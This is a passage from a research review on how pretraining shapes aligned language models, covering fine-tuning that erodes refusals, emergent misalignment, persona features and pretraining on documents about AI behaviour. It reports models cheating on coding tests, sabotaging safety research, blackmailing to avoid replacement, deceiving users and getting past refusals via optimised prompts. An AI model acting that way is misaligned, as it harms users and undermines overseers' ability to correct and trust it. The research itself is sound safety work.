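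A rival explanation gives pretraining no special role. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they train on something new. The paper shows that Llama 2 and Mistral models became less safe after fine-tuning on mathematics, on code and on judging whether a text is positive or negative. If forgetting is the whole explanation, safety training is vulnerable because it interferes with learning the new task, not because it was brief. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including the small share of weights that safety depends on and the similarity between the new data and the safety data. Several of these could be true at once.

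### What harmless fine-tuning does inside the model

Harmless data are a fairer test of reversion because they contain no harmful answers to imitate. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on as few as 100 ordinary examples, none containing a refusal. Harmful replies rose from almost none to as many as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those whose updates conflicted most with safety.

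Guo and colleagues passed each layer's activations through one model's final step to see which tokens that layer favoured. After the harmless fine-tuning, refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but compliance words gained strength earlier and ended up ahead. They conclude that the model still detects harm, but that fine-tuning has disrupted the link between detecting it and refusing.

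They place the disruption in the last layers, using a measure of sharpness. For one block of weights it is

λ = max over v of the average of (g·v)²,

where v is a direction of length 1 in the space of those weights and g is the gradient of the log probability of a correct refusal. If λ is large, a small change to the weights can greatly alter the chance of refusing. Safety training had made λ about a hundred times smaller in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning made it 11.2 times larger in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for a similar measure on science questions.

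The increase in λ may be partly a result of the model no longer refusing. Gradients of this kind grow when a model gives the correct reply a lower probability, so λ should rise in any model that has stopped refusing. That wouldn't explain why λ kept falling in the middle layers, so the fall is better evidence that the change was local. The team also replaced activations in one model with those from the other and found the largest effect in the final layer. But activations there almost completely determine the next token, so we would expect the largest effect there wherever the damage began.

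Guo and colleagues also point out that a few safety examples restored refusal, and that starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut harmful replies by 50% without any further training. The second result doesn't show that anything from safety training survived, because Qi's base models responded to such phrases even more strongly without ever having had safety training. The first result would be good evidence that something survived if a base model needed more examples to reach the same level of refusal. Jain and colleagues made that kind of comparison with plot twists.

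Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, studied chat models that other developers had adapted for medicine, law or finance. A medical version of Llama 2 7B still refused plain harmful requests, but 31% of computer-optimised prompts got past its refusals. Writing the original chat model's refusal direction into the medical model's weights reduced this to 4%, while using the medical model's own direction reduced it only to 25%. The parts of the model that respond to the original direction had evidently survived the medical training. These parts may well date from pretraining, since chat models' refusal directions also work in some base models.

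Fine-tuning on harmful data may do a different kind of damage. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated the model's refusal directions less and less, and the directions themselves moved. They argue that fine-tuning displaces the structure behind refusal rather than merely leaving it unused. Their measurements are compatible with Guo's if harmless examples mostly strengthen compliance while harmful ones also change how the model represents the request.

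### Little information, few tokens, easily undone

Researchers often treat three claims about safety training as one: that it is superficial (it adds little information), shallow (it changes few token positions) and reversible (a little further training undoes it). Ji and colleagues, for example, cite Qi's work on shallow alignment as evidence that alignment is superficial. Hypothetical cases show that each claim can be true without the other two.

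Suppose developers train a model to answer every request by repeating the letter "a", and continue training until it can no longer write anything else. The rule takes only a few bits to state, so the change is superficial. But it affects every token, and undoing it would mean repeating much of pretraining.

Suppose a model has memorised 100,000 arbitrary yes-or-no verdicts and gives each one as the first word of a reply. Training then replaces them with a new, equally arbitrary list. This change is as shallow as possible because it affects only the first word, but specifying the new list takes about 100,000 bits. Undoing the change would require teaching the model the whole old list again, because no verdict helps to predict another.

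A model trained to reply in an invented language with 10,000 new words has learned a great deal, and every token it writes has changed. Training it on a hundred English replies might still be enough to switch it back to English, because it never lost the ability to write English.

Reversibility is the weakest evidence that training reuses what the model learned in pretraining. It shows that the old behaviour is still available, as English was, but the behaviour that training added could be entirely new. Finding that training added little information is better evidence, because the abilities must then come mostly from the base model, but training could still have added a small new circuit.

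The shallowness of safety training supports the specific claim that it reuses behavior learned in pretraining, but only when combined with Qi's finding that base models mostly stop helping once a reply opens with an apology. Together, these results suggest that pretraining supplies much of what follows the opening. They don't show what triggers the opening "I cannot". The trigger acts before the model writes the first token, so it would look just as shallow whether it was built entirely in safety training or already formed in pretraining.

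## Does alignment training select a character learned in pretraining?

In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its text, and that post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The model writes the Assistant's replies when it talks to users, so the Assistant's traits should largely explain how the finished system behaves. For example, a model may open its reply with "I cannot" because the Assistant is a character who would refuse. Marks and colleagues credit several earlier writers with the idea, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, who both wrote about it in 2022.

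The persona selection model is more specific than the claim that post-training reuses features from pretraining. A model could use those features to refuse requests without simulating a character. Post-training could also build new features that extend the Assistant without changing what kind of character it is.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this reply to this request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of the idea, training works like Bayesian updating, and each example changes the probabilities of the characters that the Assistant might be. If P(h) is the probability of character h before the example, x is the request and y is the reply, then the probability afterwards is

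P(h | x, y) = P(h) P(y | x, h) / Σ P(h′) P(y | x, h′),

where the sum runs over all the possible characters.

In an invented example, the Assistant can only be careful (probability 0.9) or malicious (0.1), and the reply contains insecure code.

| Request | Character | Probability before | Chance of insecure code | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding task | Careful | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 26% |
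| Ordinary coding task | Malicious | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 74% |
| Asks for insecure code | Careful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 89% |
| Asks for insecure code | Malicious | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 11% |

One piece of insecure code that nobody asked for raises the probability of the malicious character from 10% to about 74%. If the user did ask for it, a careful assistant would probably write it too, so the probability rises only to about 11%.

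The calculation predicts the direction of the change better than its size. If every example counted as fresh evidence, a second piece of unrequested insecure code would raise the 74% to about 99%. Even requested code would make the malicious character the more likely one after 19 examples, because 0.9 is slightly more than 0.8. Real training has much weaker effects. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version, in which fine-tuning only updates such probabilities, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

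### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour on many other subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned chat models, including GPT-4o, to answer coding requests with insecure code. Some of the models' answers to questions unrelated to code then advocated enslaving humans.

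Most answers in the original work remained normal. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. This comparison supports the persona selection model, because only the code's apparent purpose had changed.

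Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and also by using RL to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. RL gives the model no text to imitate, so the broader misbehaviour probably drew on something the model already had. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

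*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests another explanation in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety alignment. If so, the model might only be returning to how it behaved before safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. That version scored 7% for misalignment, all from a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Lack of safety training was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and bad advice caused it even when there was no safety training to erode.

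A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly, supporters could have said that training had selected a well-meaning but poor programmer.

One of the post's authors replied that the code in the training data looks deliberate. The assistant had only a few lines to fill in, and these always contained a vulnerability. The author estimated that in about a sixth of cases, the lines gave every user of the computer full access to a file. The critic answered that untrained programmers also do this to make error messages go away.

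The dispute depends on how often insecure code in the pretraining text comes from malicious authors, which neither side had measured. Suppose the invented example has a third character, so that the Assistant is careful with probability 0.7, careless with probability 0.2 and malicious with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the careless and malicious characters each write insecure code with probability 0.5. One unrequested example then raises the probability of the malicious character to only about 30%. Further examples can't raise it above a third, because the careless character is just as likely to write them. The persona selection model still predicts some increase, but the size depends on how often such code comes from malicious authors.

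The results of a different experiment are harder to explain with both accounts, as the critic partly conceded. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. Few modern writers use such names, so the obvious inference is that the writer lived in the 19th century.

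Other results fit the persona selection model less well. When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Versions trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the prediction. The rates are low, so the result may be due more to the model's size than to a flaw in the theory.

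The resulting character may also be less coherent than the word "character" suggests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data became worse at playing different characters. When answering questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and gave less consistent answers to repeated questions in the same role. Fine-tuning apparently damaged the models' ability to tell characters apart, as well as changing which one they played. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

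### Features for bad characters

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, the model should already have features for that character, and those features should influence its behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for them using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

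The feature must therefore have existed before the training on bad advice. Its response to pretraining documents suggests that it formed during pretraining, but GPT-4o had already been post-trained, which could have changed the feature or its influence.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open chat models. About a fifth of the candidates they picked by hand produced misalignment when added, while features drawn at random from those that had shifted most almost never did. The strongest hand-picked feature, in Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on harmful advice.

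The team then searched a million web pages from Olmo 3's pretraining mix for text that activates these features. They used this collection because the four models' pretraining data is not public. Many of the top pages described villains, manipulation or domination, and others were sarcastic opinion pieces.

Fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not reliably make the models misaligned. The researchers removed web clutter from the human-written text and presented it as an assistant's replies to suitable questions. Gemma 3 fine-tuned on this data gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and where it reached that rate, 32% of its answers were incoherent. When it was instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that another model wrote based on the same pages, misalignment reached 10.4%, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. The misalignment rate was 4.0% when the new questions and answers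 were based on random pages.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than teaching the model a new one. This fits the success of the machine-written answers, but it doesn't explain why the human-written text failed, since it also appeared as the assistant's replies. The model's incoherence may have hidden an effect, or the style of machine-written replies may matter in a way the persona selection model doesn't cover. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that attaching a character to the role is separate from learning it. Its models could learn a character's values in pretraining, but most of the difference in behaviour appeared only after post-training.

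### Directions older than post-training

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and co-authors, describes a simpler way to find such features. A model writes replies as, say, an evil character and then as a harmless one. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless replies from those for the evil replies gives a persona vector for evil, much as the refusal direction was found. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found that adding such vectors produces the traits, and that prompts and fine-tuning both shift a model's activations along them. Fine-tuning a model on evil replies may therefore work much like telling it to play an evil character.

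In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when these directions form, using 17 copies of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining. They looked at evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. To draw a trait out of a base model, they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text.

Usable persona vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens, although the one for humour stayed weak until the end. The vectors kept changing after that, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final form. Even so, adding vectors from early in pretraining to the fully post-trained model made it show more of the corresponding traits.

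This is the clearest evidence here that features formed before post-training can still affect how a post-trained model behaves. The early vectors also come from long before midtraining, so the sample conversations the Olmo team added then can't explain them. The evil and sycophantic directions had less effect after DPO, which suggests that alignment training reduced their influence without removing them.

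The result has three limits. In Apertus 8B, a second model family, most evil vectors from pretraining had almost no effect after post-training. The researchers added directions but never removed them, so the model may not normally rely on them. None of the four traits is part of the Assistant's normal character, so the experiment can't show that the Assistant's good conduct is built from parts learned in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) has a similar limit. It found that emotions can be read from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of instruction-tuned models, but this doesn't show how either kind of model uses the information.

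Nadaf removed directions of this kind to test whether emergent misalignment depends on them. Nadaf ran the same Qwen chat model on a set of replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, largely shared across four subjects.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Adding the directions to the original model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

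But the model trained without these directions also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.90 to zero. Removing the directions may therefore have stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson at all, leaving nothing to spread to other subjects. The directions also came from a chat model, so they may not date from pretraining. A stronger test would combine the two approaches by finding a direction in a base model, removing it throughout alignment training, and checking whether the model still learns to behave well.

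### Changing what an example implies

In inoculation prompting, developers keep the bad replies in the training data but change the prompts to ask for them. Anthropic found that training its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, Claude no longer expressed this desire. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

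*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that the unwanted character can survive inoculation. The experiment used data that leads models to identify as Hitler, which they did in 31% of answers without inoculation. Inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but did so nearly 100% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. The effect on misaligned answers in general was much weaker. Inoculation lowered them from 11% to 6%, and restoring the prompt raised them to 13%. Results also varied a good deal between the two inoculation prompts tested.

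A supporter of the persona selection model could say that the Assistant had learned to play Hitler on request. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to behave a certain way whenever a certain prompt appeared. If that explanation is right, a prompt could confine the behaviour to conversations that include it, even if the prompt gives no innocent reason for the behaviour.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this question. They fine-tuned two chat models on four behaviours, including flattering the user and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under its training prompt than under other prompts. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from their default state.

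Behaviour learned under a prompt far from the default tended to remain limited to that prompt, while behaviour learned under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" also appeared under many others. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how confined the behaviour was to that prompt was 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the distances were measured first, this result is closer to a real prediction than most of the evidence for the persona selection model.

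Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it new behaviours under that prompt. The gap in flattery between the training prompt and other prompts fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points, and the gap in exploiting flaws in coding tests fell from 18.5 to about zero. They conclude that the model has a default character that influences all the others, and that training under a prompt close to this default changes all the characters.

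However, average activations reflect every difference between two prompts, including length and subject as well as character. In one comparison, the gap for flattery fell to 16.9 even though the first round of training left the distance from the default almost unchanged, so distance is not the whole explanation. Still, the results suggest that inoculation could work partly by moving training away from the default Assistant, and not only by making bad behaviour look innocent.

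### Behaviour outside the character

Marks and colleagues concede that assistants sometimes behave in ways that no plausible character would. Models good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. One Claude model correctly worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Some near-gibberish strings make models comply with harmful requests, although nobody would expect them to persuade a helpful person.

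Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the language model's limits as a simulator, just as an author who knows no chemistry may write a chemist who makes elementary mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the persona selection model harder to refute, because any counterexample can always be blamed on the language model simulating a character poorly.

In one experiment that is harder to explain as poor acting, the Assistant's preferences affected text the model wrote as the user. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip would decide whether the assistant solved a probability problem or planned how to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the message, it wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model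 typically gave the two results about equal probability.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters that the model simulates, or the model itself may have acquired preferences. The second explanation fits what they call the shoggoth view, named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. The operating system view is at the other extreme, where the model just runs the simulation and only the characters have aims.

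A strong form of the shoggoth view, in which the model pursues hidden aims of its own, has little support so far. If it were true, we might expect some sign of those aims outside the chat format, but there post-trained models mostly continue text as a base model would. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.

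The router view is an intermediate possibility in which post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters learned in pretraining. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate a well-informed character who lies. Or, whenever the subject comes up, it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case the system misleads its users although no character is lying, so a tool that looks for features of dishonesty might find nothing.

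### Could more reinforcement learning outgrow the character?

RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without starting from a character. Networks with random initial weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on human games. As developers put more compute into RL, language models might acquire aims that did not come from any character.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why this may not have happened yet. A pretrained model can already simulate many kinds of people pursuing goals, so adapting that ability is probably easier than building a new one. And most post-training rewards behaviour that a knowledgeable, helpful person could plausibly show. The second reason would weaken if developers trained models for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. Marks and colleagues' impression, which is not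 based on measurement, is that the persona selection model did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

Another commenter on their post expects RL to distort the Assistant gradually. Training for success at long tasks might first lead the Assistant to stop counting a convenient falsehood as a lie. Later it might turn useful habits, such as gathering resources, into goals in their own right. The result would have developed from the Assistant but would no longer resemble any character in the pretraining text.

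A heavily trained model could reuse much of what it learned in pretraining and still behave in ways that its original characters would not help us predict. Marks and colleagues' own comparison with evolution is consistent with this. A bat's wing and a human arm evolved from the same ancestral limb, yet knowing how an arm works tells us little about flight.

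## Does changing the pretraining data change the aligned model?

If pretraining shapes how an aligned model behaves, two models pretrained on different text should still behave differently after identical alignment training. Testing this prediction gives the strongest kind of evidence on the question because it varies the pretraining data while keeping the alignment training the same.

### An early test with marked text

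*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of these experiments, used models with only 124 million parameters. An automatic classifier scored every sentence of the pretraining text for toxicity, which covers insults, threats and similar language. In the most successful method, the researchers added a "good" or "bad" marker to each sentence, and the model learned from both kinds. They then had it write text that began with the "good" marker. This text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model with ordinary pretraining.

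The team also gave some models ordinary pretraining for the first half or the first nine tenths of the data, and marked text only after that. When the aim was to avoid writing personal details such as phone numbers, the score was 0.0013 with marked text throughout, 0.0018 with marked text in the second half and 0.0023 with marked text in the last tenth (lower is better).

However, the models that started earlier also saw more marked text, so the amount may have mattered more than the timing. None of the models went through separate alignment training afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the differences would have survived it.

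### What a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues did include that later training. Their four models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on during 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. For one model, the researchers removed documents that matched a list of AI-related keywords, about 9% of the pretraining total. For two others, they added machine-written news reports, research papers and film plots in which AI systems behaved well or badly. These additions made up about 1% of the text.

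The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. 2,671 of the questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the machine-written documents covered the situations in them. The researchers held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, and produced no documents for them.

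The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
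| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data had by far the largest effect, which persisted through post-training on more than two million conversations and a round of DPO. Afterward, the ordinary model was at 34% and the model pretrained with the added documents was at 9%.

The evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse is weaker. Filtering lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 31%, but the broad keyword list removed much more than stories about evil machines. It also removed technical articles on machine learning and documents that merely combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous".

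The 45% is also close to what guessing would produce. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Of the base models, the one trained on ordinary text had the strongest preference for one position, which may have pulled its score towards 50%.

A variant of the experiment gives clearer evidence that text about AI can make a model less aligned. When the researchers included the documents about badly behaved AI only in the last billion tokens of base training, the base model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time, and 68% on the held-out questions, rates too high to be explained by guessing.

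Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so the team could afford only one run of each version. Their error bars therefore cover changes in the wording of the questions but not differences that might appear between training runs of the same model.

The gap remained after post-training partly because post-training had little effect. With the instruction "You are an AI assistant", the closest match to the base models' prompt, post-training lowered the ordinary model's rate only from 45% to 41%. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

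Other models did well on the matched questions without any documents written for them, so special documents are evidently not the only way to get a low score on this test. Given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, Olmo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 13% of the time and Olmo 2 7B 8%. Olmo 3 shares most of its SFT and DPO data with Tice's models, but it had more than ten times as much pretraining and went through further post-training.

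The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining also had a lower misalignment rate after post-training than the ordinary model (21% against 34%). Tice's team suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to train away. When the model saw these documents only at the end of base training, the rate after post-training was about 42%, so whether they help or harm can depend on when they are introduced.

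### How far the effect spreads

The documents were so similar to the test that they came close to teaching the answers. For each matched question, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The gain was similar on the held-out questions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain it. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk, so the held-out set doesn't show that the effect extends to other kinds of behaviour.

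Less closely matched documents worked much less well. One version used public-domain novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. The novels totaled about 880 million tokens, more than the 500 million tokens of matched documents used to midtrain a comparable model, but they reduced misaligned choices far less. Tice and colleagues suggest that novels are mostly plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not be able to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions. They also acknowledge that the matched documents may have done better mainly because they resembled the test.

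The models' broader character hardly changed. On a questionnaire about general traits such as openness and agreeableness, the four base models gave similar answers. The one trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored lower than the ordinary one for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of these differences. All four models developed emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Under the persona selection model, we would expect some resistance if the documents had given the Assistant a thoroughly good character.

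Adding the documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to 45%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning, but the ability to follow precise instructions didn't change. The average fell similarly, to 46%, with the documents about badly behaved AI, so the drop probably has little to do with good conduct. It could come from any large addition to a carefully tuned mix of text, or from chance differences between runs.

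### Early or late?

A developer with a finished base model would prefer to add such documents at the end. Tice and colleagues tried adding about 500 million tokens of them, either during midtraining only or during an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. The table compares these models with the one trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of documents spread throughout base training. The figures show misaligned choices on the matched questions, and the post-trained models had no special instruction about how to behave.

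| Documents about well-behaved AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| After midtraining | 1% | 15% |

Documents added last in training had the strongest effect on the base model, but much of their advantage disappeared in post-training. The final model was still almost as good as one trained on eleven times as many documents spread throughout training. Tice's team conclude that adding the documents late captures most of the benefit. The midtraining version doesn't fit a simple rule about timing, since it fell between the other two in timing but ended up worse than both.

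*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reaches a different conclusion about values. It added short first-person comments to about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant character judged the document it had just read against a written list of principles. One model saw these comments throughout pretraining and another saw them only at the end. Both models learned from the same comments, so the comparison doesn't have the problem in Korbak's, where starting earlier also meant seeing more.

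The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments had not been written to cover, and counted how often each model chose a risky action such as deception. Among models with three billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, the early version chose risky actions 19 percentage points less often than the late one and 18 points less often than a model with no comments. Both versions resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) better than the model without comments, but on this test the late version did at least as well as the early one.

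The two studies may disagree because they taught different things. Tice's documents described situations very like the test questions, and concentrated training at a late stage may be enough to teach those. A general set of values may need to be learned in many different contexts, which pretraining provides and a short final stage does not. The result on dilemmas calls for some caution, though, because the early version beat the late one by only about 4 points in a smaller model with less pretraining, and the researchers trained each version once.

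The advantage on dilemmas also depended on post-training. It appeared only when the same generator wrote both the fine-tuning replies and the pretraining comments, following the same principles. With ordinary replies to the same prompts, the early model gained little. Raising the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to as much as 60% made the models harder to jailbreak but had little effect on their dilemma results, so more safety data of that kind did not replace the early comments.

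Tice's team also tested whether the effects last by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Elasticity predicts that the models should drift back towards how they behaved at the end of pretraining, but they mostly kept their post-training behaviour. An earlier, smaller test had seemed to show such a drift, but it disappeared when the team used more data. The ordinary model had little alignment to lose, so the more useful case is the model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining. Post-training had roughly halved its rate of misaligned choices, and the extra training on harmless data didn't undo this.

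Further training did more damage in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. After 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models did worse on the dilemmas, though those with early comments kept their lead. On one set of plainly worded harmful requests, the rate of harmful replies rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. So pretraining on good values doesn't seem to make refusals harder to undo.

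### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested Tice's documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on 340 million tokens about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same supervised training and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

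On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in Tice's experiment, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three models also did much better than Tice's models, which left less room for the documents to help.

This order did not hold in more realistic tests. Seven of these used chat and measured, for example, whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules, deceived users in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, or blackmailed someone to avoid being replaced. The two kinds of document led to similar scores on five of the seven. On a sixth, which involved difficult trade-offs about human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better. The documents about well-behaved AI led to a better score only on the blackmail test.

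In the agent tests, models could secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution. Individual results went in both directions, and the three averages did not differ significantly.

Models trained on either set of documents also had chat scores at least as high as those of the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment, however they ended, may have made the subject more prominent for the model. It also raises the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising tests, in which case higher scores would not mean better behaviour.

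The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the gap.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens of base training | Similar to o4-mini, amount of pretraining undisclosed |
| Dose | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion in the late versions | 0.34 billion tokens |
| Timing | Throughout, or near the end, mixed with other text | After pretraining, with no other text |
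| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | SFT and RL for reasoning, without safety examples |
| Answers | No written reasoning | Reasoning first |
| Tests | Two-option questions and personality questionnaires | Two-option questions, chat and agent tests |

OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That is not much less than in Tice's late versions, which had a strong effect, but it was probably a far smaller share of the model's training data. If the model had already been trained on ten trillion tokens, for example, the documents would have added about 0.003%, compared with about 0.09% in Tice's late versions. On the other hand, OpenAI's documents came last and without other data mixed in, which should have made them more effective.

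The documents might have had a more lasting effect if they had been added earlier in training, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* suggests with its results on dilemmas. RL for reasoning may also have outweighed the documents' effect. Scores on six of the seven chat tests rose during RL in all three models, and OpenAI reports that on tests unlike the training documents, this rise mattered more than the choice of document.

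The lack of safety training could have made the effect of the documents easier or harder to see. OpenAI left it out so that it would not hide that effect. But if an assistant has to learn in post-training that it is the character the documents describe, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, then training only on mathematics and code may never have taught it this.

These explanations may be unnecessary, because the two studies don't contradict each other. Where both teams asked the same questions, both found an effect. Tice and colleagues didn't run chat or agent tests like OpenAI's, since their models were too weak for realistic agent work. If they had, they might well have found the same fading. The safest conclusion is that documents about AI change how a model answers questions resembling those documents, but it is still unclear whether they change what it does elsewhere.

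### Removing knowledge

Filtering pretraining data has a more dependable effect on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make open-weight models safer by preventing them from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so a user can remove any safety training that is easy to undo.

They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on biology that could be used in weapons. They then removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of these terms. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged midtraining documents and restored the harmless ones. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Tice's team later used the model trained on unfiltered data as the starting point for their ordinary model.

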